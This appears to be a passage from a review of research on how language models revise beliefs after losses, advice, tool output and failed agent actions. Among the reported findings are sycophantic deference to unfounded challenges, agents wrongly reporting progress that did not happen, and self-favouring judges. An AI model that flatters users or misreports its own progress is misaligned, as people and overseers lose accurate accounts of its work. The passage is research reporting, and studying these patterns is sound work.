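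In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% of the stake. The models were small or inexpensive, such as GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. Each started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was fixed at $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of games. When models chose their own bets, from $5 to $100, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 5% for Gemma-2-9B to 72% for Llama.

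The researchers also measured how much the bet rose as a share of the remaining money. When the models could choose their bets freely, this share rose by an average of 58% after a loss and 28% after a win. Much of the difference may be arithmetic rather than a stronger reaction to losses, because a loss shrinks the balance and makes the same bet a larger share of it. The researchers also counted every decrease as zero, so random variation can only push the average up.

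Suppose a player with $100 tosses a coin before every round to decide whether to bet $10 or $20. This player ignores all results, yet the same measure gives a rise of about 40% after a loss and 17% after a win. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise mechanically and describe it as a measure of exposure to risk, not purely of larger bets.

Their follow-up experiment on Llama gives better evidence that the choice after a loss matters. Llama went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a bet of up to $70 once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. But when it couldn't change its bet, Llama usually stopped at its first loss, so much of the difference came from whether it kept playing.

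The researchers recorded bets and searched the models' written reasoning for certain phrases, but did not ask the models how likely they were to win. Five of the six models wrote about recovering losses more often when they could choose their bets. A model that bets more after losing may wrongly believe that a win is due, but it may also be trying to recover its losses, which is not an error of belief. Some prompts stated the 30% win rate, and a model that accepted it had no reason to change its estimate after a loss.

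Bets can also stay much the same when beliefs change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes a game in which players know the odds and bet on where a coin is hidden. People bet much more when the odds improved, while the models' bets changed less. DeepSeek bet about 90% of its money whatever the odds, so its bets would hardly have shown a change in belief.

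People tend to take more risk after a loss that is still open, such as a fall in the price of a share they hold, and less once they have settled the loss. *Representation Without Control* (Walsh and Barkett, 2026) tested whether language models do the same. The researchers described open and settled gambling results to several models and asked for the next bet and a preferred level of risk. Larger settled losses led to higher bets than a small settled loss, the opposite of the human pattern. The experiment again measured only choices. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers also found an internal signal that distinguished open from settled results, but strengthening or weakening it did not reliably change the bets.

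### Selling winners and keeping losers

Investors often sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost value, a pattern known as the *disposition effect*. They could do this because they believe prices will return to their old level or because they are reluctant to accept a loss. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to know what the investors expect.

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) simulated markets in which agents based on 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3, traded one share over 20 rounds and earned a bonus for accurate price forecasts. An agent was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be a net seller when the price was above what it had paid. Controlling for the agent's forecasts reduced the difference only to 3.3 points. In a simpler analysis, which did not adjust for the round or the market, doing so reduced it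 from 5.0 points to 1.6.

In the fuller analysis, beliefs about future prices explain little of the effect, but its cause is still uncertain. Each share was always worth 14 units, and the agents knew this. The researchers also treated 14 as the purchase price of the shares each agent started with. Until an agent bought more, a "gain" therefore meant the share was trading above its true value, which is a good reason to sell. Controlling for forecasts may not remove this problem, since an agent can expect a high price to last for several rounds and still sensibly sell.

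The agents' forecasts depended heavily on recent price changes. When the latest return was one percentage point higher, the return they expected over the longest forecast period was 0.4 to 0.6 points higher. Like the studies of number forecasts, this analysis did not separate rises from falls. Not all markets of this kind produce human-like mistakes. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices usually stayed near the true value, and most models forecast prices better than people did.

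Two other trading experiments provide weaker evidence about beliefs because their analyses rely on the agents' decisions, not on stated expectations. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) compares 16 agents with a strong tendency to loss aversion and 16 with a weak one, and tests whether they keep their trading style after losses. The behaviour of all four models fitted loss aversion, least clearly in DeepSeek. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's loss aversion depends on context, such as how close the price is to its all-time high. An agent that keeps a failing strategy may have learned too little from its losses, or it may have lowered its expectations correctly but still be unwilling to give up the chance of recovering its money.

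## Confirmation and contradiction of a model's own answer

A question with two possible answers can reveal a model's belief more directly than a bet or a trade, which makes it a better test for a confirmation asymmetry. Researchers can measure the model's confidence in its answer, confirm or contradict that answer, and measure the confidence again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, ran this test and found two opposing biases. Models became more confident in an answer when they could see that they had given it, but they also gave too much weight to advice against it.

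### The two-turn experiment

In the first turn, the model chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. In the second turn, it received advice that supposedly came from another language model, then gave a final answer. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, which got about three quarters of such questions right.

The researchers varied three things in the second turn:

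- whether Gemma could see its first answer or saw "xx" in its place
- whether the advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was blank
- how accurate the adviser supposedly was, from 50% (no better than a coin toss) to 100% in steps of 10 points

This makes 36 versions of the second turn, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions once in each.

Researchers could not run the "xx" version on people, who remember what they have just said. A language model's only record of its first answer is the text in its context, which an experimenter can delete. The researchers also measured Gemma's confidence from its token probabilities, so Gemma never had to state a number that might influence its second answer. The raw probabilities were too extreme, so they used 40,000 other questions to rescale them to match how often Gemma was right.

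The Bayesian benchmark is calculated from the model's initial confidence and the adviser's stated accuracy. A model that is 80% confident should rise to 90% if an adviser with 70% accuracy agrees, and fall to 63% if the adviser disagrees. If the advice is blank, the model's confidence should not change.

### The effect of seeing its own answer

Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when the answer was hidden from it and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. All of the changes to visible answers followed opposing advice. After such advice, Gemma changed 85% of its hidden answers but only 39% of its visible ones. When the advice was blank, it still changed roughly 12% of its hidden answers. These changes came from randomness in Gemma's word sampling and small differences in the prompt, not from evidence.

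The same effect appeared in Gemma's confidence, which ended 21 percentage points above the benchmark when the advice was blank and the answer was visible, although Gemma had learned nothing new. This is a choice-supportive bias if the effect depends on the answer being Gemma's own. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment but told Gemma that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect disappeared, with no significant difference between how often Gemma changed hidden answers (31.3%) and visible ones (33.2%).

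That result is also odd because Gemma gave some weight to its own answer and none to the other model's, while a Bayesian would do the reverse. The other model's answer is evidence, since a similar model is probably right more often than chance, but Gemma's own answer adds no information that Gemma didn't already have.

Gemma might also have copied its visible answer instead of answering the question again. The researchers tested this with a task that Gemma always got right, choosing which of two numbers was even. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when they left its correct answer in place, so it did not copy blindly. The test is less informative about the latitude questions, where Gemma was often uncertain and had less basis for rejecting the answer shown.

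A third control tested whether the source of the information mattered. Gemma had learned the latitudes in training, but its first answer was in the prompt, and models might simply rely more on the prompt. The researchers invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt too. Gemma still changed only 17.2% of its answers when they were visible, compared with 33.2% when they were hidden.

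Other researchers have found signs of this bias using different methods. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) adapts tests of human memory and evaluation for 19 models, and reports that models may favour their initial choice when they credit or rate options.

The bias could also be one reason Claude kept choosing the same slot machines, since its prompt listed all its previous choices. A habit of repeating its own choices could look like a low learning rate for losses.

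### The weight of opposing advice

To measure the response to advice separately from this bias, the researchers looked at cases in which Gemma could not see its first answer. They divided each actual change in confidence by the change expected from Bayesian updating. The average ratio was 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.10 for supporting advice. When Gemma could see its first answer, the ratio for opposing advice was 2.0 after subtracting the boost from seeing the answer.

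These ratios compare changes in percentage points, which exaggerates the difference. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its answer and receives advice from a source that is 70% accurate. If the source disagrees, a change 2.58 times the Bayesian one would lower the model's confidence to about 37%, which is 2.3 times the correct shift in log-odds. If the source agrees and the model gives the advice the same excessive weight, its confidence would rise to 96.5%. That is only 1.6 times the Bayesian change in percentage points, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. Equal weights could therefore produce a ratio well below 2.58 for supporting advice. The actual ratio of 1.10 is even lower than this example predicts, which suggests that some of the asymmetry is real.

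The overweighting itself is easier to establish, because Gemma followed advice from an adviser with 50% accuracy on two-option questions, which provides no information. When this adviser disagreed and Gemma could not see its first answer, Gemma changed its answer more than half the time if its confidence had been below 77%. The threshold was 92% for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 96% for one with 70%. A Bayesian switches when the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, so Gemma switched as if the 50% adviser were right 77% of the time and the 60% adviser were right 92% of the time.

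The switch was also abrupt. Just below the tipping point, Gemma nearly always gave in, and just above it, Gemma nearly always held firm.

### Which results held in other models

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiment on Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o, with harder latitude questions for GPT-4o. The last six rows of the table give the model's final confidence in its first answer minus the Bayesian benchmark, in percentage points.

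| Measure | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing advice, ratio to Bayesian change | 2.58 | 3.40 | 2.44 |
| Supporting advice, ratio to Bayesian change | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.08 |
| No advice, answer hidden | 0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| No advice, answer visible | 21.0 | 14.4 | 13.6 |
| Opposing advice, answer hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Opposing advice, answer visible | 8.6 | 0.7 | −25.0 |
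| Supporting advice, answer hidden | 5.1 | 2.7 | −1.5 |
| Supporting advice, answer visible | 9.0 | 6.9 | 4.7 |

All three models had both biases. In the two Gemma models, the biases largely cancelled when the model could see its answer and received opposing advice. Because of this, Gemma 3 27B ended within a point of the benchmark on average, and a test of this condition alone would have shown little sign of either bias.

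After opposing advice, GPT-4o changed its answer almost as often when it could see that answer (84%) as when the answer was hidden (88%). Seeing the answer mattered mainly without advice, when the model changed 0.7% of visible answers and 35% of hidden ones.

GPT-4o's ratios are less reliable than Gemma 3 12B's. GPT-4o's confidence in a hidden answer fell by 15 points even with no advice, about half the shortfall after opposing advice. The researchers did not subtract this drift when they calculated the ratios for hidden answers, so the ratio for opposing advice is too high and the one for supporting advice is too low. Gemma 3 12B had no such drift, and its results are the best evidence for the asymmetry.

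OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the researchers could measure only how often it changed its answer. It did so 42.6% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 18.1% when it was visible, so it also favoured its own answers. A small DeepSeek chat model did not respond sensibly to advice. It changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47%) than when the adviser disagreed (34%). All of these models are now well out of date.

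The pattern carried over from trivia questions to mathematics problems. The researchers fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, using its initial confidence, the advice and whether the answer was visible. The same fitted model predicted Gemma's confidence and changes of answer on the mathematics problems.

### Advice, deference and outcomes

The researchers set the advice themselves instead of using a real adviser, so it was as likely to contradict Gemma's right answers as its wrong ones. Gemma could not have detected this because it received each question separately. If it had discounted the stated accuracy, it would have given the advice too little weight, so discounting cannot explain the result. But because the advice was unrelated to the truth, the researchers could not check whether Gemma's confidence after advice matched how often it was right.

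The larger limitation is that the experiment tested how models respond to advice rather than to outcomes. An outcome settles the question, while an adviser's disagreement leaves it open. After an outcome, the model still has to work out how to answer the next question and how far to trust itself, and the experiment measured neither. A model that gives in too easily to an adviser might still learn too little from its own failed predictions.

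Gemma may also have deferred to the speaker without judging the strength of the evidence. Training on human feedback can encourage this tendency, known as *sycophancy*. Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy is not the whole explanation, because pure deference would not make models defend answers they can see. They also argue that a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement. This second argument is weaker, because a model that already agrees with the speaker has little room to defer.

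Models change their answers under pressure that contains no evidence. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, asked models multiple-choice questions and then repeated a short challenge nine times. When the challenge was "You are wrong", accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 41.0% to a low of 29.1% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and from 31.5% to a low of 19.1% for GPT-4.1-nano. Gemini's accuracy moved by less than 3 points when the researchers only repeated the question. GPT-4o was steadier, and its accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 89.5% to 84.1% when each challenge came with a rewording of the question.

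These falls could have happened even if the models abandoned right and wrong answers equally readily. Suppose a model gets 80% of five-option questions right and then changes one answer in ten at random. It loses 8 points on answers that were right and gains half a point on answers that were wrong. If it starts at 10%, the same changes raise its accuracy by a little over one point. On a very hard test, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and improved by roughly 2 points.

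### Admitting a mistake without being told

A model can also correct itself when nobody has challenged it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked the models for examples of people who met two conditions, such as a politician born in New York City, or for the child of a named parent. They kept wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked separately, for instance by naming a different birthplace. Then they put each wrong answer back after its original question and let the model continue writing.

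The models seldom took these answers back, even though they had the knowledge to do so.

| Model | Wrong answers retracted, two-condition questions | Wrong answers retracted, parent questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11% | 3% |
| Olmo2-7B | 13% | 2% |

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activity, to separate true answers from false ones on other trivia questions, and treated its score as the model's internal belief. Wrong answers that the model didn't retract scored high, as if they were true, and answers that it retracted scored low, whether or not they were correct. So a model could give the right birthplace when asked directly and still represent the wrong politician as a correct answer.

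The link appears to be causal. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards "false", the models retracted more than 70% of all answers, including many correct ones. When they pushed it towards "true", retractions almost disappeared.

Part of the failure occurred simply because Llama often ended its reply right after the answer, which left no opportunity for a retraction. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that Llama had to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers to the two-condition questions. Adding "is" did not help with the parent questions, and Qwen and Olmo rarely stopped so early.

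These results fit a choice-supportive bias, because the models treated answers as true even though they rejected those answers elsewhere. But Yang and Jia did not attribute the wrong answers to another source, so the models might have been just as reluctant to correct someone else's wrong answers.

### Correct answers lost after using a tool

Evidence from tools is closer to an outcome than advice is. A program's output, for example, can show that a calculation was wrong. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the beliefs of three open models with 9 to 30 billion parameters on four sets of difficult multiple-choice questions, before and after the models ran Python code or searched Wikipedia.

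Using a tool raised the probability that Qwen3-Coder-30B gave to the correct option by 17 percentage points on average. But when the model had already given that option at least 80%, the probability fell by 15.5 points on average, and 15.9% of these cases went from a right answer to a wrong one. In one case, Qwen gave 99% probability to an option stating that two expressions both gave the right number of combinations. Python output confirmed that the expressions were equal, and Qwen then switched to an option that gave only the number.

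Harmful revisions therefore became more common as the prior belief in the correct answer grew. This is partly arithmetic, because a model cannot lose a right answer it did not have, and a belief of 95% can rise by only 5 points. Suppose a tool is equally likely to raise or lower a belief by 2 in log-odds. From 90%, the belief goes to either 98.5% or 55%, an average fall of 13 points. From 10%, it rises by 13 points on average. The tool would seem to help weak beliefs and harm strong ones, even though it is useless on balance.

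The same arithmetic can also account for Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmful changes grow relative to helpful ones almost exactly in proportion to the prior odds. If a tool always left the model nearly certain of an answer, right or wrong, a model that started at 90% on the right answer would lose about 90 points in a harmful change and gain about 10 in a helpful one. That ratio, 9, equals the prior odds, as does the ratio of 4 for a model that started at 80%. The proportion would hold even if confident models were no more likely than others to be misled.

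To estimate the size of the arithmetic effect, the researchers kept every prior belief, randomly reassigned the observed log-odds changes among the cases, and counted how often belief in the correct option fell from above 50% to below it. Among cases with a prior of at least 80%, this happened in 16.3% of the real data and 5.5% of the shuffled data. When they shuffled only among questions of similar difficulty from the same data set, the figure was 10.3%. So the arithmetic effect alone accounts for about a third of these drops, and arithmetic and difficulty together account for nearly two thirds. In a second group, where the prior exceeded the usual belief after tool use in similar cases, the figures were 15.3% in the real data, 6.1% with the full shuffle and 10.2% with the shuffle by difficulty.

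That leaves 5 or 6 percentage points. Measurement noise could explain some of this gap, because high readings tend to fall when repeated. Shuffling breaks the link between the prior and the change, so the shuffled baseline doesn't account for this effect. A better baseline would be how often the model loses the same confident answers when it reconsiders them without a tool.

The finding also concerns a model's belief in the *correct* option, not its confidence in whichever option it favors. A model that gives 95% to a wrong option gives the correct one at most 5%, so if a tool leads it to the correct answer, that counts as help for a weak belief. The model cannot tell from its own confidence whether the option it favors is correct, so the data do not show that a model should ignore tools whenever it is highly confident.

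Another experiment gives stronger evidence that models misjudge what they are told. The researchers took cases in which a tool had led Qwen to switch from a confident, correct answer to a wrong one, and rewrote the misleading idea as a short clue. They then gave all three models the same clue with different introductions.

| Introduction to the clue | Right answers lost, average of three models |
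|---|---|
| An external tool reports it | 50% |
| It is additional reference information | 44% |
| The model's earlier reasoning may have overlooked it | 69% |
| An external tool reports it, but tools can be wrong | 19% |

The rates are high because the researchers selected cases where the idea had already caused harm, so the differences between rows are more informative. A tool, a reference work and a second thought may deserve different amounts of trust, but suggesting an oversight adds no evidence for the clue, and it caused the most harm. The share of answers Qwen3.5-9B lost ranged from 85% with that introduction to zero with the warning. When the researchers gave Qwen3-Coder-30B the introductions without a clue, it lost at most 10% of its answers. The wording did little by itself, but it strongly affected how much weight the models gave the clue.

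### What stated confidence measures

The experiments on advice and tools measured beliefs using token probabilities. In many others, the model reports how confident it is, which may not measure how likely its answer is to be correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would receive it, or to say "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they rated their confidence. The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and four reasoning models, among them Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

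Kumaran then compared how well stated confidence predicted the later choice with how well it predicted whether the answer was right. On average, the AUROC was 0.16 higher for the choice. The gap was similar in reasoning and non-reasoning models. Rescaled token probabilities showed no such gap. In the non-reasoning models, these probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.62 to 0.80) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.68).

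A gap like this could arise even if a model's stated confidence were a genuine estimate of whether its answer was right. If the model committed whenever its confidence was above 60%, confidence would predict the choice perfectly, even if it was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not whether the answer was right (0.49).

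This does not quite settle the matter. If a model's sense of certainty is a noisy estimate of the truth, and the model uses it both to state its confidence and to decide whether to commit, the noise will also predict the choice but not the truth. Evidence from the models' internal activations fits either account. In Gemma 4, a linear probe applied just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had been told that it would have to choose. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

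On both accounts, a model's stated confidence can change because the model becomes more or less willing to stand by its answer, even if the answer's chance of being right changes little. This matters most for studies of a model's confidence in its own performance. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models privately rate their chance of winning after each round of a debate. Only one side can win, so the two chances can't add up to more than 100%, and if both sides say 75%, at least one is overconfident. But the excess may partly reflect the models' readiness to keep defending their positions. The result applies less directly to event forecasts, because a model that states a 20% chance of a rate cut is not vouching for an answer.

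Overconfidence also complicates the Bayesian benchmark. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time. A source with 70% accuracy disagrees, and the model lowers its confidence to 75%. With a prior of 90%, the benchmark is 79%, so the model has overreacted. With a prior of 70%, the benchmark is 50%, so the model is still far too confident. Someone who measures only stated confidence would detect the overreaction but not the remaining overconfidence.

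Token probabilities are a good alternative to stated confidence only for some models. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer by the time it writes it, so the probability of the final token is a poor measure of its earlier uncertainty. In four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make for reasoning models, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probabilities did.

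## Agents that carry a record of their successes and failures

An agent that writes and runs code often finds out within minutes whether the code worked, and the result stays in its context for the rest of the job. Some researchers have measured how a record of these results changes the agent's stated estimate of its chance of success. Others have measured only what the agent does next, which can change even when the stated estimate does not.

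### Nine coding contracts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) had each language model act as a software contractor and consider nine job offers, one after another. Every job was a short Python task that paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. In a single reply, the model estimated its probability of success and accepted or declined the job. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. All earlier offers, code and results stayed in its context.

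The researchers drew the jobs from 271 tasks that every tested model could solve and 193 that none could. Each model worked through all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable jobs, so half of the jobs at each position were solvable, regardless of which jobs came before. From its record, a model could learn at most that it was failing more often than it expected.

If a model estimates its chance of success at 0.7, that estimate implies average earnings of 0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $1, or $0.40, per contract. If the true chance is 0.5, the model breaks even on average, so over nine contracts the estimate overstates its expected earnings by $3.60.

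Every model's average stated probability was above 50% on both the first and ninth contracts. GPT-4.1's stated probability hardly changed, it kept accepting about as many contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its stated probability only somewhat, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers, as a perfect forecaster would. Its profit rose, although it got no better at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

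A model can make money just by being choosier. If it accepts only the half of the contracts it is most confident about and solves 65% of those, it earns $0.15 per offer, while a model with the same judgement that accepts everything earns nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable, mainly by becoming choosier. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all of the Sonnet models, so general ability did not guarantee learning.

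### How far confidence should have fallen

A forecaster whose confidence stays above 50% has not necessarily underreacted to its record. Suppose it starts at 70% with a prior worth ten observations, or Beta(7,3). By the ninth contract it has seen four successes and four failures on average, so a correct update puts its estimate at 11/18, or 61%, which is still overconfident.

An estimate that barely moves is harder to justify. A forecaster whose estimate fell by only one point after four successes and four failures would need to have started with a prior equivalent to about 150 observations. The prompt also included a warning that some contracts were very challenging, which was a reason not to hold a strong prior about them.

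GPT-4.1 may have ignored its successes and failures, or it may have given the successes too much weight. When half the outcomes are successes and half are failures, an estimate also stays at 70% if the learning rate for successes is 2.33 times the rate for failures. Barkan and colleagues averaged over all histories and did not analyse successes and failures separately, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

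In their design, a model that accepts the first contract in every run would succeed in exactly 256 runs and fail in the other 256, so researchers could easily compare its average probability for the second contract in the two groups. The forecaster with the Beta(7,3) prior should raise its probability to 73% after a success and lower it to 64% after a failure. The correct fall is more than twice the correct rise, so equal changes would be a sign of bias.

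Such an analysis would have to account for the prompt, which told models to take particular care over contracts they had accepted and failed, because those showed overconfidence. It did not ask for the same care over successes, so models that reacted strongly to failure might only have been following instructions.

The models also received results only for the contracts they accepted. Suppose four of the first eight contracts are solvable, and a model accepts those four and two others. Its record shows four successes and two failures, a rate of 67%, although it could solve only half of what it was offered. An overconfident model accepts contracts and fails at them, which can correct its confidence, but an underconfident model declines contracts and receives no evidence that it would have succeeded.

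### Stated odds and decisions

Claude Sonnet 3.5's decisions changed much more than its stated probabilities. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion. They found that models fairly consistently accepted contracts when the stated probability was above some threshold, which was higher than the 50% a risk-neutral contractor would use. A model with a threshold of 70% gives losing a dollar 2.33 times as much weight as gaining one. If it rates most contracts between 72% and 80%, lowering every rating by six points makes it refuse about half of the contracts it would have accepted.

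They conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given the stated probabilities, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. They used the thresholds to calculate how much each model valued each level of profit, and confirmed that the models valued larger profits more highly. But any threshold between 0% and 100% gives that result, so the check could not have failed. The consistency of the thresholds is better evidence, though a model that accepts 95% of contracts will fit a low threshold at least 95% of the time, whatever its stated probabilities mean.

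The stakes also never changed. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer, and models kept answering even when it was so high that they should mostly have abstained. They scored lower, often much lower, than if they had acted on their own stated confidence.

The contract experiment covers models released up to late 2025. The researchers switched off the reasoning models' hidden reasoning, because otherwise those models could have solved a task before estimating their chances. The experiment may therefore underestimate what current models learn from a record when they can reason about it.

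### Confidence in the middle of a task

Barkan and colleagues also tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on much longer tasks. The models worked on 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of coding agents, and could make up to 70 tool calls on each problem. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually fixing the problem.

All ten models were overconfident, and only GPT-4o became much less so as it worked. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve and more slowly on problems they went on to fail. As a result, their estimates separated successes from failures better in the early steps, but later worse than they had at the start. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

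Since a rational forecaster's expected update is zero, its average confidence over many tasks should stay level, or usually fall if it starts too high. The Sonnet models' average rose instead. But the evidence was a stream of command outputs, and no model got feedback on whether its fix had worked before giving its last estimate. The experiment therefore tests how models interpret signs of progress, not how they respond to a failed prediction.

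Later models showed the opposite trend under a different method. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. A separate agent built on the same model read the unfinished work at three points and estimated the chance of success. Another read only the finished code change.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate after 25% of the steps | After 50% | After 75% | Estimate from the finished change |
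|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

As the agents grew more doubtful, their average confidence moved closer to their actual success rate, and Claude's fell below it. But the drop barely helped distinguish successful runs from failed ones, because it was about as large in both. Perhaps work looks unpromising when half-finished and convincing once it is finished.

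The judge was a separate agent that had not done the work itself, so this does not show that newer models have overcome the Sonnet models' problem. Researchers could test whether doing the work matters by showing the same steps to the agent that took them and to a fresh copy, then comparing the two estimates.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether judges favour work from their own model. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 percentage points higher than those of other companies' models, while Gemini rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. GPT's changes worked more often, which could explain part of both gaps.

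### Progress that did not happen

The most recent evidence comes from *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested models controlling simulated household robots. It gave eight models released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, 100 tasks such as finding bread and eating it. Before each step, the model reported whether its previous action had made progress, changed nothing or undone something. It also forecast which parts of the task it would complete and gave its confidence in that forecast. The simulator sometimes interfered without telling the model, for instance by making the robot drop an object.

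Models kept the same forecast from one step to the next 87.5% of the time, and 90.9% of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. When a model revised its forecast, accuracy rose by 36 to 59 percentage points on average, depending on the model.

Confidence in an unchanged forecast generally moved sensibly, rising after the model reported progress and falling after it reported a setback or received an explicit error. But the reports were often wrong. The models recognised real progress fairly well, but they often reported progress when nothing had changed and missed many setbacks. In one case the robot had dropped its bread, and the model inferred from the empty hand that the robot had eaten the bread. Confidence also rose after false reports of progress, though by less than after true ones.

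This is a different kind of asymmetry from unequal learning rates. An agent could give good and bad news the right weight and still become overconfident because it mistakes bad news for good. Some of the missed setbacks may reflect a reasonable expectation. The simulator interfered less than once per run on average, so an ambiguous scene was more likely to mean that all was well. But in most cases the evidence was plainly visible in the next image or in the text describing the scene.

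Recent models are also still overconfident before they begin a task. In *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate on command-line tasks by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38. All the models lowered their predictions on a harder set of tasks, but by less than their performance fell.

### Repeating a call that has just failed

In many agents, the software copies each failed tool call and its error message into the model's context, then asks the model to continue. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested whether this record makes the model less likely to repeat the call. In six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, the record made them more likely to repeat it.

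The main test used a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. For each situation, Gumaan prepared a faulty call, such as one with a misspelt tool name. He then measured how likely the model was to write exactly that call, before and after the failure appeared in its context. On average, each token of the faulty call became about 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls (the faulty one, the correct one and two other wrong ones), the faulty call's share of the probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

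The record contains both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. If *a* is the faulty call and *C* is the earlier context, the total change splits into two parts:

- copying effect = log P(*a* | *C*, call, neutral reply) − log P(*a* | *C*)
- message effect = log P(*a* | *C*, call, error message) − log P(*a* | *C*, call, neutral reply)

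The last two columns of the table give the effects in natural-log units. Positive numbers mean that repetition became more likely, so a useful error message should have a large negative effect.

| Model | Share of probability before | Share after | Would repeat the call exactly | Copying effect | Message effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% | 21.7 | 2.2 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% | 16.1 | 2.5 |
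| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% | 9.9 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% | 18.3 | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% | 11.7 | 2.2 |

Copying accounts for 83% of the total. The correct call also became more likely, since it shares most of its text with the faulty one, but its probability rose much less. The error message further increased the chance of repeating the faulty call slightly, perhaps because it often repeats the tool's name and the faulty argument. When three of the models repaired faulty Python programs, copying dominated even more, although the real error messages pushed them slightly away from the failed code.

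Gumaan also compared the error message with an invented message saying that the same call had worked. The two messages had nearly the same influence. The call was more likely to recur after the failure message, but only by 0.8 log units on average, compared with a total effect of about 17. This isn't quite a test of learning from successes and failures, because an agent usually has no reason to repeat a call that worked either.

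The result resembles the choice trace in the slot-machine experiments, which makes a player repeat its last choice whether it won or lost. It also suggests that models might stick with answers they can see simply because they copy them. However, Gemma resisted copying obviously wrong answers, so copying is probably not the only cause of its choice-supportive bias.

The effect also appeared when a model chose its own actions. Qwen2.5-0.5B attempted 24 office tasks, and 31% of its failed calls were exact repeats of a call that had already failed. In one run it correctly converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried to save the result with the same faulty call five times in a row. A second recorded failure of the same call made the model even more likely to repeat it.

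These models are tiny by current standards. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in larger models because they copied less. A line fitted to all six models reaches zero effect at about 38 billion parameters, but Gumaan warns against relying on it because leaving out one model can shift that point to as low as 20 billion or as high as 79 billion. Nobody has reported the same measurement on a frontier model.

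### What the text of a failure costs later

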